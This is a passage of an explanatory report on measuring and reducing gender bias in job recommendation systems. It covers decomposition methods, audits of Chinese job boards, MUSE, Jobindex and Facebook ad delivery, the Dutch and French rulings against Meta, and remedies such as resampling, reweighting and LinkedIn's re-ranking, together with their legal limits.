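The raw gap is €1.70. To split it, suppose women's preferred hours stayed the same, but the jobs recommended to them paid as much as those recommended to men with the same preference. Women's average would then be 40% of €15 plus 60% of €12, or €13.20. The explained part of the gap is the €1.20 between this figure and the men's average of €14.40, and it arises because more women want part-time work. The remaining €0.50 is unexplained and comes from the gap between women and men who want the same hours.

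Economists call this an Oaxaca decomposition. With several criteria, the formula is

raw gap = γ_m · (Z_w − Z_m) + (γ_w − γ_m) · Z_w

Here Z_w and Z_m are the average criteria and qualifications of women and men, and γ_w and γ_m describe how these translate into pay for each group. The first term is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part. A negative total means women's jobs pay less. Both terms are negative in the example, but they can have opposite signs.

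Real job seekers differ in too many ways for a simple table. Bied and colleagues used the following steps to study MUSE, the French recommender:

1. They chose what to hold constant, including the wage, occupation, contract, hours and commute people wanted, and their experience and skills. They left out other information that MUSE uses, such as the number of children and the text of the CV.
2. They removed people whose gender a model could predict with more than 95% confidence, because these people had too few counterparts of the other gender. This cut one week's sample from about 359,000 job seekers to 234,000.
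3. They trained one model to predict a feature of the recommended job, such as its pay, and another to predict the probability that the person was a woman. Both models used only the information chosen in step 1.
4. They subtracted each prediction from the actual value and measured how the two remainders were related.

The last step estimates the conditional gap, τ, in the equation

Y − m(Z) = τ · (G − p(Z)) + error

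The technique, called double machine learning, uses two predictions, m(Z) and p(Z). Y is the feature of the job, and G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

Holding search criteria and qualifications constant can reverse a gap. Among the comparable job seekers, the jobs MUSE recommended to women were on average 0.2 km closer to home than those it recommended to men. Once Bied and colleagues accounted for these factors, the women's jobs were 0.4 km further away.

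The result can depend heavily on the prediction model. Women's top recommendation was 3 percentage points less likely than men's to be in a male-dominated occupation with one type of model, and 11 points less likely with another. Bied and colleagues consider their results consistent across models. The direction was always the same, but the size of the gap varied more than threefold, which matters when judging how serious it is.

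The explained part may still be unfair. A woman may ask for a lower wage because she expects employers to offer her less, and the resulting gap would count as explained. The unexplained part may reflect a relevant difference that the researchers did not record.

### The de-biasing correlation coefficient

A debiasing method can make women's and men's lists more alike by moving the items that each gender favours, or by scrambling the lists. Krause and colleagues propose the de-biasing correlation coefficient (DCC) to distinguish between the two. It compares the lists before and after debiasing to check whether the items that moved were those that one gender had disproportionately chosen.

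One test used adult education courses. The calculation starts with the choice ratio, the number of times a group chose a course divided by the number of times the group saw it. For a class on baking a vegan Black Forest cake, the ratio was 38% for women and 9% for men, so women who saw the class were about four times as likely to choose it. A debiased recommender should move it down women's lists and up men's.

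For each group G, the DCC uses the group's choice ratio divided by the other group's, and the average number of places each course moved down that group's lists:

DCC_G = Spearman correlation of (relative choice ratio, places moved down)

DCC = (DCC_women + DCC_men) / 2

A Spearman correlation compares two orderings. If the courses that women favoured most strongly fell furthest in women's lists, and the same was true for men, the DCC would be 1. A value near zero means that the changes had little to do with gendered choices, and a negative value means that debiasing made the bias worse. (The formula in the paper counts moves up as positive, which would make −1 the perfect score, so the version here follows the authors' explanation instead.)

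In Krause and colleagues' test, three debiasing methods were about equally accurate, with NDCG scores of 0.72 or 0.73, but their DCCs were 0.35, 0.72 and 0.91. The researchers had designed the method with the highest DCC themselves. The method that scored 0.35 had shown no significant debiasing effect under an earlier version of the DCC, so the result depends on how researchers define the measure.

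The DCC also does not measure how far the items moved, so tiny changes in the right order would score 1 and leave most of the bias in place. A random recommender would probably score above zero because it moves each group's favourites down, but moving down courses that both groups like would lower its score. Researchers therefore need to read the DCC alongside a measure of the remaining gap. They also need to know what people saw and what they chose, and many datasets do not record both.

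### One recommender, different verdicts

The recommender in the Facebook example shows "developer" to everyone who likes a certain page and "nurse" to everyone else. The table applies several measures to this recommender. The measures based on scores count only those two occupations.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | No difference, because the system has no gender field |
| Recall at 1 | 17% for women and 17% for men |
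| Absolute unfairness | 0 |
| Non-parity, one overall average | 0 |
| Non-parity, item by item | 0.05 |
| Value unfairness | 0.10 |
| Epsilon for "developer", from the lists | 1.39 |
| Conditional gap among people who want developer jobs | 60 percentage points |

The last row assumes that people want the job they already hold. The system shows "developer" to 16 of the 20 male developers but only one of the five female developers. It shows "nurse" to 16 of the 20 female nurses but only one of the five male nurses. Overall recall is therefore equal for men and women, although the system fails most of the women who want to be developers and most of the men who want to be nurses.

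## What audits of working job platforms have found

Researchers and campaigners have tested job platforms in China, France and Denmark, and the delivery of job adverts on Facebook. Auditors from outside a platform can only create fictitious users or buy adverts and record the results, while those inside can run the system on real people's records but are often checking their own work.

### Four Chinese job boards

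Zhang and Kuhn tested China's four largest job boards from outside, using pairs of fictitious job seekers. On each board they created 560 profiles covering 35 types of job, four cities and two age groups, about 25 and 35. The jobs ranged from administrative assistant, which mostly women do, to software engineer, which mostly men do. Both people in a pair had the same type of job and wanted another of that type in the same city. Between July 2020 and April 2021 the profiles received 177,320 recommendations, drawn from 81,231 adverts.

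About one recommendation in eight (12.4%) went to only the woman or only the man in a pair. The figure ranged from 8.1% to 15.7% across the four boards. Gender may not explain all of this difference. Job boards often spread applicants across vacancies, so two women with identical profiles might also get slightly different lists. Consistent differences between the jobs recommended to the woman and those recommended to the man are better evidence of bias.

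| Women's jobs compared with men's | Jobs that only one of them saw | Full lists |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience required | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Employer with 1,000 or more staff | 2.7 percentage points less likely | 0.3 points less likely |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

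The gaps across the full lists are small because most jobs appeared on both. A 0.2% difference in the average advertised salary of about 206,000 yuan is roughly 400 yuan a year. The education requirements did not differ significantly. An earlier version of Zhang and Kuhn's paper emphasised the wording gap of 0.58, which excludes jobs that both people saw.

Zhang and Kuhn examined the 172 words and phrases that appeared most often in the adverts. Of these, 36 were significantly more common in the jobs that only women saw, including "maternity leave", "flexible schedules", "patient" and "careful", as well as words about faces and figures. Another 22 were more common in the jobs that only men saw, including "leadership", "decision-making", "overtime", "night work" and "commission".

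Zhang and Kuhn identified stereotypical words using word lists from earlier research, two online surveys and ChatGPT, rather than their own judgement. They scored each word from 0 to 4 by how many of these four sources linked it to one gender. All four linked "patient" to women and "leadership" to men.

Stereotypically female wording explained about 9% of the variation in which member of a pair saw a job, while pay, education, experience and company size together explained about 1%. An audit that recorded only pay and job level would have missed most of the difference.

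The pay gap was larger in male-dominated occupations, and the gap in required experience was larger for older applicants and senior posts. The gap in female wording was largest for people seeking entry-level jobs or jobs in female-dominated occupations.

The profiles stated no preference about hours or travel, so the boards treated two people who had asked for the same thing differently. This could save time for the many women who want flexible hours, but a woman who wants to travel and lead a team will find it harder to get suitable recommendations. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards could ask people what they want instead of guessing from their gender.

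There is more evidence that recruiters' reactions added to the differences. When recruiters viewed a pair's profiles more, the pair later received less similar lists, with a larger gap in female wording. Views of the woman's profile accounted for all of that link with wording. For example, recruiters offering jobs with flexible hours may have looked at women's profiles more often, and the boards may then have recommended similar jobs to those women. This evidence is only suggestive, because profiles in fields with many vacancies would attract more views, and there would also be more jobs to recommend.

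The main limitation is that both profiles in each pair specified the same narrow type of job, so the audit could not show whether a board steers women from engineering towards administration. The profiles also represented well-educated people in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, with salaries about twice the urban average. The boards may have changed their software since 2021.

### MUSE, the French recommender

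Bied and colleagues audited their own system, MUSE. They ran it for all 358,682 people registered with the French employment service in one region during a week in April 2022, and examined the first job on each person's list. The service was not using the audited algorithm to issue recommendations, so the results show only what MUSE would have suggested.

| Women's first recommendation compared with men's | Everyone | People with enough counterparts of the other gender | The same people, comparing those with the same criteria and qualifications |
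|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2.3% lower | 1.6% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 2.0 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Permanent contract | 4.0 points less likely | 3.4 points less likely | 1.4 points less likely |
| Executive post | 0.4 points less likely | 0.9 points less likely | 0.2 points less likely |
| Male-dominated occupation | 41 points less likely | 22 points less likely | 3 points less likely |

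An occupation counts as male-dominated if women make up less than 20% of the people looking for work in it. The 41-point gap falls by almost half in the second column, before Bied and colleagues adjust for anything. They had already left out people whose gender a model could predict almost with certainty, many of whom were probably looking for work in the most segregated occupations. The small gaps in the last column therefore provide little evidence about those occupations.

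Bied and colleagues report that search criteria and qualifications leave 17% of the pay gap unexplained. That figure is 0.4 divided by 2.3, but the two numbers describe different groups of people. The 0.4 is the unexplained gap among people who have counterparts of the other gender. The total gap in that group is 1.6, so a quarter of it remains unexplained.

The raw pay gap also depends on who is included. It was 1.2% among people with counterparts of the other gender who found work during the test weeks. Differences in who is included may explain why *Toward Job Recommendation for All*, another evaluation of MUSE, gives a raw gap of only 0.7%.

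*Jobs that match what people asked for*

Recommendations with lower pay or shorter hours may reflect what a woman asked for. Bied and colleagues therefore also checked whether the recommended jobs met each person's own criteria for occupation, wage, contract, hours and distance. Women's recommendations met slightly fewer criteria than men's. Among comparable people the gap was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one extra unmet criterion for every 18 women.

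MUSE met women's stated wishes less well than men's, but it is unclear whether this is a fault. The jobs women applied for also met fewer of their stated criteria than men's did, by 0.029 on the same scale. The forms may not capture everything women care about, or women may be avoiding jobs where they expect rejection. MUSE reproduced the difference without any information about which explanation was right.

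*Comparison with hires and applications*

MUSE did not widen the gender gaps among actual hires in pay, work in male-dominated occupations, hours or contracts. Among people with the same criteria and qualifications, the jobs women took had 1.1 fewer weekly hours than men's, while the jobs MUSE recommended to women had 0.7 fewer. Women were 3.4 percentage points less likely than men to get a permanent contract and 2.7 points less likely to have one recommended, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Comparing the recommendations with job applications gave a similar result.

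Distance from home was an exception. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than comparable men, and took jobs 1.7 km closer. But MUSE recommended jobs to women that were about 0.5 km further away than those it recommended to men. Leaving the gap in people's behaviour out of the recommendations probably made them worse for women, because many women seem to have wanted a shorter commute.

MUSE was still slightly more accurate for women, as in *Toward Job Recommendation for All*. Among people who found work, its top 20 recommendations included the right job for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men.

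### Candidate lists on a Danish recruitment platform

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, published in March 2026, compares the candidates an algorithm suggested to recruiters at the Danish company Jobindex with those the recruiters chose. It therefore provides no evidence about which vacancies women see when they look for work. One of its two authors works for Jobindex.

Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit an employer's vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has compared the text of the CVs with each advert and suggested 100 candidates. Recruiters can use or skip these suggestions. The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters looked at the suggestions for 37,070 of these and skipped them for the other 21,695. They contacted candidates about 1.35 million times in all.

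The study divides the share of women with online CVs who appeared on a list by the same share for men. A ratio below 1 means women were less likely than men to be listed. To make the lists comparable in length, the researchers counted only as many of the algorithm's top suggestions as the number of candidates the recruiter contacted.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top suggestions, all vacancies | 0.70 |
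| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.85 |

By this measure, a woman was 30% less likely than a man to be among the algorithm's top suggestions, and 19% less likely to hear from a recruiter who didn't use those suggestions. These figures do not prove that women were treated unfairly, because the study's comparison group was everyone with a CV online, whether or not they were qualified for the vacancy. If employers had more vacancies for electricians, who are mostly men, than for nurses, who are mostly women, the ratio of women's chances to men's would fall below 1 even if every list were fair.

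For the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions, the algorithm's ratio was 0.71 and the recruiters' was 0.85. A shortage of vacancies in female-dominated occupations cannot account for this difference, because the vacancies and the CV database were the same in both cases.

The study raises the possibility that the algorithm may have learned from older, more biased decisions. It learned from candidates' replies to recruiters, and until September 2021 recruiters could see candidates' names and photos in the search results. Jobindex then hid both and stopped asking new users for their gender. If the algorithm did learn from those older decisions, it preserved a bias that had since weakened among recruiters.

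Recruiters who looked at the algorithm's suggestions before doing their own searches contacted women at a rate closer to men's, and the improvement came from those later searches. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.79 for people picked from the algorithm's list and 0.88 for people the recruiters found themselves. The researchers think seeing the suggestions influenced the later searches, perhaps because recruiters tried to balance a list that had too few women.

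That is plausible, but the recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and its industry. The two groups of vacancies may have differed in ways that also affected the gender balance. Assigning vacancies at random would have settled the question.

The balance also varied widely between occupations. Recruiters were 41% less likely to contact women than men with CVs in the same category about work as electricians and 27% less likely about childcare, but 39% more likely about executive management. Without the same breakdown for the algorithm's suggestions, it is impossible to say in which occupations the algorithm did worse than the recruiters.

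### Job adverts on Facebook

A job advert on a social network can reach people who are not looking for work and have never said what job they want. The employer chooses a broad audience, and the network's software selects who within it sees the advert, based partly on cost and predicted clicks.

If 2% of men and 1% of women would click on an advert for mechanics, and showing it costs the same for everyone, each click from a woman costs twice as much as one from a man. Software that tries to get the most clicks for the money will therefore show the advert almost entirely to men. This can happen even when men and women are equally interested, because other advertisers may pay more to reach women, which makes it cheaper to show the job advert to men.

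Researchers have audited platforms by buying job adverts and recording who saw them. Zhang and Kuhn name two main earlier studies of this kind, Ali and colleagues (2019) on Facebook's ad delivery and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021). Researchers using this method either rely on the statistics that platforms give advertisers or assemble their own audience. They have less control over people's qualifications than Zhang and Kuhn had with their paired profiles.

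Imana and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing adverts for jobs that need similar skills. Selling cars and selling jewellery both require sales skills, so under their definition a fair system would show the two adverts to the same proportion of women. If far fewer women saw the car advert, a difference in sales skills could not explain the gap.

*The Global Witness tests*

The campaign group Global Witness posted adverts for real jobs on Facebook in the UK without targeting either gender. Men made up 96% of the people shown the advert for mechanics and 75% of those shown the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people shown the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those shown the one for psychologists. The gender mix of Facebook's users cannot explain this pattern, because some adverts went mostly to men and others mostly to women.

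The tests do not show whether Facebook widened an existing gap, which would require comparing the ads' audiences with the gender balance among people who do these jobs or would be interested in them. Most mechanics are men, so a 96% male audience might have matched the occupation quite closely, but it would still leave nearly all women unaware of the vacancy.

According to the US broadcaster KVIA, Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland and South Africa. Its work led to four complaints by the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French organisation Fondation des Femmes.

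*The Dutch and French rulings*

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. A practice is indirectly discriminatory if it looks neutral but disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* identifies the ruling as Opinion 2025-17.

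The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*. The Institute treated showing job adverts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta had a duty not to discriminate when showing them. The Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The complainants therefore did not have to prove how the algorithm worked, which would have been very difficult from outside.

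The Institute also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and take steps to counteract them. Meta had not shown that it was doing so. *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (Rijkaart, 2025), a letter from the Dutch interior minister to parliament, reports that more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures. That figure is an average across all the Institute's cases, so it is a weak guide to what a company of Meta's size will do.

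The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, ruling that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts treated users differently by gender and discriminated indirectly. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the companies had three months to describe their measures and that Meta rejected the ruling.

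The French body's decisions are not binding, according to Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), so such a ruling cannot force Meta to comply. If a company ignores a recommendation, the body can formally instruct it to act by a deadline and, if that fails, publish a report naming the company.

### Whether the platforms widen existing gaps

An audit can show that a platform amplifies a gender gap only if it has a baseline to compare the recommendations with. The MUSE audit has the best baseline because Bied and colleagues had records of the same job seekers' applications and hires. MUSE reproduced most of the gaps in those records and narrowed some. This is fairly good evidence that this one system doesn't amplify gender gaps, though the audit covers only the first recommendation and leaves out the people whose gender was easiest to predict.

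The strongest sign that an algorithm amplified gender bias comes from Jobindex, where its lists of candidates were less balanced than the recruiters' choices for the same vacancies. But this result is about recommending candidates rather than jobs, and the algorithm may have been reproducing an older bias instead of amplifying a current one. The Facebook tests found by far the most unbalanced results, but they had no comparison that could show whether the system was reproducing bias or amplifying it.

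The paired profiles on the Chinese boards differed only in gender, so the boards created the gap between the two people in a pair. That gap may have been much smaller than the one between real women and men in the same occupations, so a board could treat otherwise identical people differently without making the labour market as a whole more unequal.

The size of the gaps probably depends a lot on how much information each system had about the jobs people wanted. The Chinese boards and MUSE had data on the job each person wanted, and the pay gaps between comparable women and men were only 0.2% and 0.4%. Facebook often has to infer whether someone wants to be a mechanic, and gender, or a proxy for it, is a strong clue. Asking people what they want reduces the need to infer it, but does not remove differences in what women and men ask for, which account for much of the raw gap in MUSE's recommendations.

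A platform may break the law even if it reproduces the existing division of jobs between men and women without amplifying it. The Dutch ruling requires Meta to look for stereotyping in its job adverts and counteract it, and the complainants did not have to show that Facebook's audience was more segregated than the workforce.

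## Rebalancing the training data and re-ranking the results

A job board can reduce gender bias without redesigning its recommender, either by changing the training data so that the model has less of a gender pattern to learn or by re-ranking, which reorders the lists the trained model produces. Both approaches work with almost any model. In the Linz survey of recruitment systems, re-ranking was the most common remedy and changing the data came second.

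### Deleting gender and its proxies

Deleting the gender field does little on its own, because proxies for gender remain in the data. Deleting the closest proxies as well often helps less than expected, because the remaining ones carry much of the same information. In the earlier example with three Facebook pages, deleting two would only narrow the gap between men and women from about 80 percentage points to 60.

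Replacing gendered words in CVs leaves other proxies for gender in place, and closing the gap completely would mean deleting real qualifications too. The survey *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* reports that systems without access to protected characteristics such as gender also tend to perform worse. If a job board deletes gender from all its records, rather than only from the model's input, it can no longer measure the gap.

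### Training on equal numbers of women and men

Resampling means choosing which records to train on so that the groups are the same size. Islam and colleagues tested it as a baseline for their own method. They drew equal numbers of women and men at random from the users whose gender they knew, and trained models on the sampled users' likes and college majors. The table compares these models with models trained on everyone.

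| Model, tested on Facebook college majors | Recall at 10 | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all users | 40.2% | 0.785 |
| Neural network, equal numbers | 31.5% | 0.442 |
| Matrix factorisation, all users | 26.7% | 0.661 |
| Matrix factorisation, equal numbers | 10.3% | 0.756 |
| Neural network, all users, trained on likes first and majors second | 55.9% | 0.376 |

For the neural network, resampling cut epsilon by almost half. The gap between women's and men's rates for a typical major fell from a factor of about 2.2 to about 1.6. But the model also became much less useful, since the right major dropped out of the top ten for more than a fifth of the users who had previously had it there.

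Matrix factorisation got worse on both measures, with lower recall and a higher epsilon. Its recall was 10.3%, while ten majors picked at random from the 101 would include the right one 9.9% of the time. A recommender can therefore barely beat chance and still treat women and men differently.

The likely cause is that resampling discards data that was already scarce. Of the Facebook users who stated a major, 8,309 were women and 5,053 were men. Making the numbers equal would mean discarding about a quarter of these users, which makes overfitting more likely. The model in the last row of the table had no fairness correction but learned from more data, and it beat the resampled models on both accuracy and epsilon. Islam and colleagues attribute its lower epsilon to reduced overfitting.

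Resampling reduced epsilon for both types of model on the MovieLens film data, where the task was to predict one of only 17 occupations. For the neural network, epsilon fell from 0.244 to 0.144, while recall at 5 fell from 57% to 44%. Resampling's failure with matrix factorisation on the Facebook data therefore does not hold generally, but accuracy fell in all four comparisons.

### Balancing each occupation

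Having equal numbers of women and men in the training data does not remove the link between gender and occupation. The Facebook page example had 100 women and 100 men, but 20 of the 25 developers were men, so the page still predicted who was a developer.

Breaking the link between liking the page and occupation requires balancing men and women within each occupation. Suppose the designers discard the records of 15 of the 20 male developers and 15 of the 20 female nurses, which leaves five men and five women in each job. In each job, four of the five men and one of the five women like the page. That makes five people in each job who like it, so liking the page no longer helps predict which of the two jobs a person has. The drawback is that the designers lose 30 of the 50 records.

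Reweighting achieves the same balance but keeps every record. During training, the model counts some people more heavily than others:

weight = (people of that gender × people in that occupation) / (all people × people of that gender in that occupation)

A male developer gets a weight of (100 × 25) / (200 × 20), or 0.625, and a female developer gets (100 × 25) / (200 × 5), or 2.5. The 20 male developers then count as 12.5 people, and so do the five female developers. The 16 men and one woman who like the page have a total weight of 12.5, the same as the developers who don't.

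Weighting makes the model more sensitive to individual quirks. The 25 weighted developers are worth only 16 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights). That is still better than the ten left after discarding. But if only one of the 25 developers were a woman, her weight would be 12.5, and her personal tastes would make up half of what the model learned about developers. If there were no women, weighting could not help. Rare occupations will often have this problem.

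Designers can also add artificial records. According to the Linz survey, Arafan and colleagues trained a candidate-ranking system on computer-generated profiles balanced by gender, and its lists came significantly closer to the intended gender mix.

Even perfectly balanced data would not guarantee equal recommendation rates, because the men and women who use the site still differ. If nursing requires a diploma that 20% of women and 5% of men hold, a model trained on balanced data will correctly learn that the diploma matters and recommend nursing to 20% of women and 5% of men.

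### How LinkedIn re-ranked candidates

Re-ranking can aim directly at a target because it works on the finished list. The best-documented example is the method LinkedIn introduced in 2018 for Recruiter, its tool for finding candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains how it worked.

When a recruiter searched for candidates, the software found everyone who met the search criteria, and a model scored them on how likely they were to lead to a successful hire. The target for the ranked list was the gender mix of everyone who met the criteria. If 40% of them were women, women were supposed to make up about 40% of the top five, the top ten and so on, down to the full list.

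The algorithm fills the list one place at a time. At place k, for a group whose target share is p:

1. It multiplies p by k, and rounds the result down to get the group's minimum for the first k places and up to get its maximum.
2. If any group is below its minimum, it takes the highest-scoring person left in that group.
3. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring person left in any group that is still below its maximum.

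This algorithm is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each place without planning ahead. In the invented example below, the target is 40% women. The next two people in the original order are a man with a score of 0.81 and a woman with a score of 0.78.

| Place | Minimum number of women so far | Original list | Re-ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
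| 3 | 1 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.89 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 0.89 | Woman, 0.85 |
| 6 | 2 | Man, 0.88 | Man, 0.90 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 0.86 | Man, 0.88 |
| 8 | 3 | Woman, 0.85 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 9 | 3 | Man, 0.83 | Man, 0.86 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman, 0.82 | Woman, 0.78 |

At place 3 the minimum rises to one woman and the list has none, so the algorithm takes the highest-scoring woman even though two of the remaining men have higher scores. At place 4 the minimum is already met, so the algorithm again takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate. The only change in who makes the list is that a woman with a score of 0.78 replaces a man with a score of 0.83.

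Geyik and colleagues measured how much such changes lower ranking quality, using a version of NDCG that treats the model's scores as the true value of each candidate. The re-ranked list scores 0.995, against 1 for the original. Re-ranking can never raise this figure, because it is calculated as if the model's scores were right. If the model underrates women, the re-ranked list may be the better one.

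*Simulations and the live test*

Geyik and colleagues first tested the greedy algorithm and three alternatives on simulated lists of 100 people, with two to ten groups and a million ranking tasks for each number of groups. The greedy algorithm kept the highest NDCG of the four. It always met the minimums with two or three groups but sometimes missed them with four or more, because several groups can fall below their minimum at the same position in the list, and only one person can fill it. The alternatives avoid this by planning ahead. Every group's scores came from the same random distribution, so the simulations don't show how the algorithms perform when a model underrates women.

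The live test ran for three weeks in 2018 and included hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the others saw the original order. The share of searches whose results met the minimum for each gender at every position in the list rose from 33% to 95%.

Geyik and colleagues also measured skew, the natural logarithm of a group's share of the list divided by its target share. For the more under-represented gender in the top 100, average skew went from −0.259 to −0.011, which means that gender went from about 23% short of its target share to about 1% short. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

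This is strong evidence that re-ranking can change who appears on a list without driving recruiters away. It is weaker evidence that women benefited, because the published figures do not show how many messages went to women or how many women got jobs. The target also limits what re-ranking can do. If only 10% of the people who meet a recruiter's criteria are women, a list with 10% women counts as representative, whatever the reasons for the shortage.

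Other re-ranking methods change lists less often. *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) builds on one that changes a list only if the list fails a statistical test. The original list in the example would probably pass, since drawing ten people at random from a pool with 40% women gives three women or fewer 38% of the time. Geyik and colleagues preferred a fixed target, partly because it is easier to explain.

*What LinkedIn has published since*

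LinkedIn has since focused more on treating everyone equally in the model and dealing with unequal outcomes elsewhere in the product. In August 2022 it announced "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when the gender mix of their search results is unbalanced, as Thier (2022) reported in *Corporate America is still too male*. The recruiter can then widen the search.

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's current principles. A model that ranks people should satisfy predictive parity, which means that women and men with the same score should be equally likely to be suitable. If they are not, engineers should look for the cause and try remedies that do not use gender, such as better training data, before resorting to ones that do. The framework treats re-ranking to match the pool of qualified candidates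 as a step product teams could take to make outcomes more equal, not as part of making the model fair.

An independent audit casts some doubt on how representative the lists are now. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran identical searches on five consecutive days and estimated candidates' gender and race from their profiles. In many searches, minority groups were underrepresented in the early places, and the first 100 places showed gender disparities. LinkedIn's published rule rounds down, which could explain part of this, since a 20% target for women allows none in the first four places. Errors in estimating gender could also affect the results. Behzad and colleagues caution that LinkedIn's system may have changed since the company described it, and they never saw a diversity nudge.

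### When the list contains jobs

The users of a job site have a gender but the listed jobs don't, so a fairness target has to concern the mix of jobs shown to women and to men, such as the average salary or the share of jobs in engineering.

Suppose a site has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and recommends a developer job to everyone who scores at least 0.6 for it, which is 300 men and 100 women. To show the job to 200 of each, the site could lower the threshold for women to 0.5 and raise it for men to 0.7. A woman with a score of 0.6 would then see the job, while a man with the same score would not. The site needs each person's gender, or a guess at it, whenever it draws up a list.

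The site could instead lower the threshold for women until 300 of them saw the job, and leave the men's lists unchanged. This isn't possible with a recruiter's list, because each woman who moves up pushes somebody else down. On a job site, the extra advert only displaces another advert on the same woman's list. She is worse off if the displaced job would have suited her better, while the only disadvantage for the men is that more people may apply.

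Few researchers have tested re-ranking on job lists. Only one of the six studies of job recommenders in the Linz survey did so. In that study, Li and colleagues reordered everyone's lists together, aiming to keep each person's jobs as suitable as possible while reducing the difference between groups in a measure such as average salary.

In LinkedIn's framework, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues set a different standard for job recommendations. They ask only that the quality of service reach a minimum level for every group, because recommending a job to one person does not use up a scarce place. A recommender can meet that standard and still steer women and men towards different jobs, as the one in the Facebook page example did.

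*Re-ranking without knowing the user's gender*

A site can re-rank jobs without using gender by setting the same target for everyone. It could run LinkedIn's algorithm with job categories in place of genders and require, for example, that at least two of every ten recommended jobs come from male-dominated occupations. Women would see more of these jobs, but so would nurses of either gender who don't want to change careers.

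*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proposes a more flexible method. It uses gender during training to work out how often to apply each of several ranking rules, then ranks jobs for new users without knowing their gender. Within each job category, it aims to rank the jobs that people are interested in equally high for women and men, so that opposite gaps in different categories cannot cancel out. The method can also set a minimum quality for each category, which prevents the system from reaching equality by giving everyone worse lists.

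The definition needs care when women and men differ in the jobs they want. Suppose 20% of men and 5% of women want developer jobs, and the system ranks the right job first for each of them. Averaged over all men and all women separately, the score for this category is 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women. The women's score cannot go any higher, so the scores could be equalised only by giving men worse recommendations. Taturyan and colleagues recognise that such gaps may partly reflect differences in interest, and offer a variant that compares only people interested in a category.

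### What the law says about using gender

Correcting a list by gender means treating some people differently because of their gender, which discrimination law normally forbids. EU law makes an exception for positive action, which compensates an under-represented group for existing disadvantages. The Linz survey reviews how far that exception extends.

The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits in cases about quotas for women in public employment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a scheme that gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a scheme with a saving clause, under which a man could still get the job if his individual circumstances outweighed the preference for women. It has been more lenient towards measures that apply before selection, as in *Badeck* (2000).

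Automatic re-ranking of candidates fits these rulings poorly. In the ten-place example, the man scoring 0.83 loses his place to a woman scoring 0.78, and nobody considers his circumstances. The survey concludes that re-ranking candidates to meet a fixed target would most likely break EU law, while balancing the training data should in principle be allowed.

The survey finds that timing also matters in United States law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about race, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing who had passed. The survey takes this to mean that re-ranking candidates after they have received their scores could discriminate against those who move down. Some legal scholars argue that employers have more freedom to take gender or race into account while they are still designing the process.

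The survey's conclusion is an interpretation, and none of the court rulings it cites concerns a recommender. A place on a recruiter's list is not a job, so a court might treat re-ranking as one of the earlier measures favoured in *Badeck*. If the survey is right, though, resampling is easier to justify legally, even though it is the weaker remedy. It greatly reduced accuracy in the Facebook test and left much of the gap in place, while LinkedIn's re-ranking came very close to its target.

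Job lists are even less settled, because the survey discusses them only briefly. A man who misses a vacancy because the site set a higher threshold for men has a fairly clear complaint. Showing the job to more women without removing it from any man's list looks safer. A platform that does nothing may also face a complaint, as the Dutch ruling against Meta shows. Methods that need gender only during training avoid part of this dilemma.

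*The EU AI Act*

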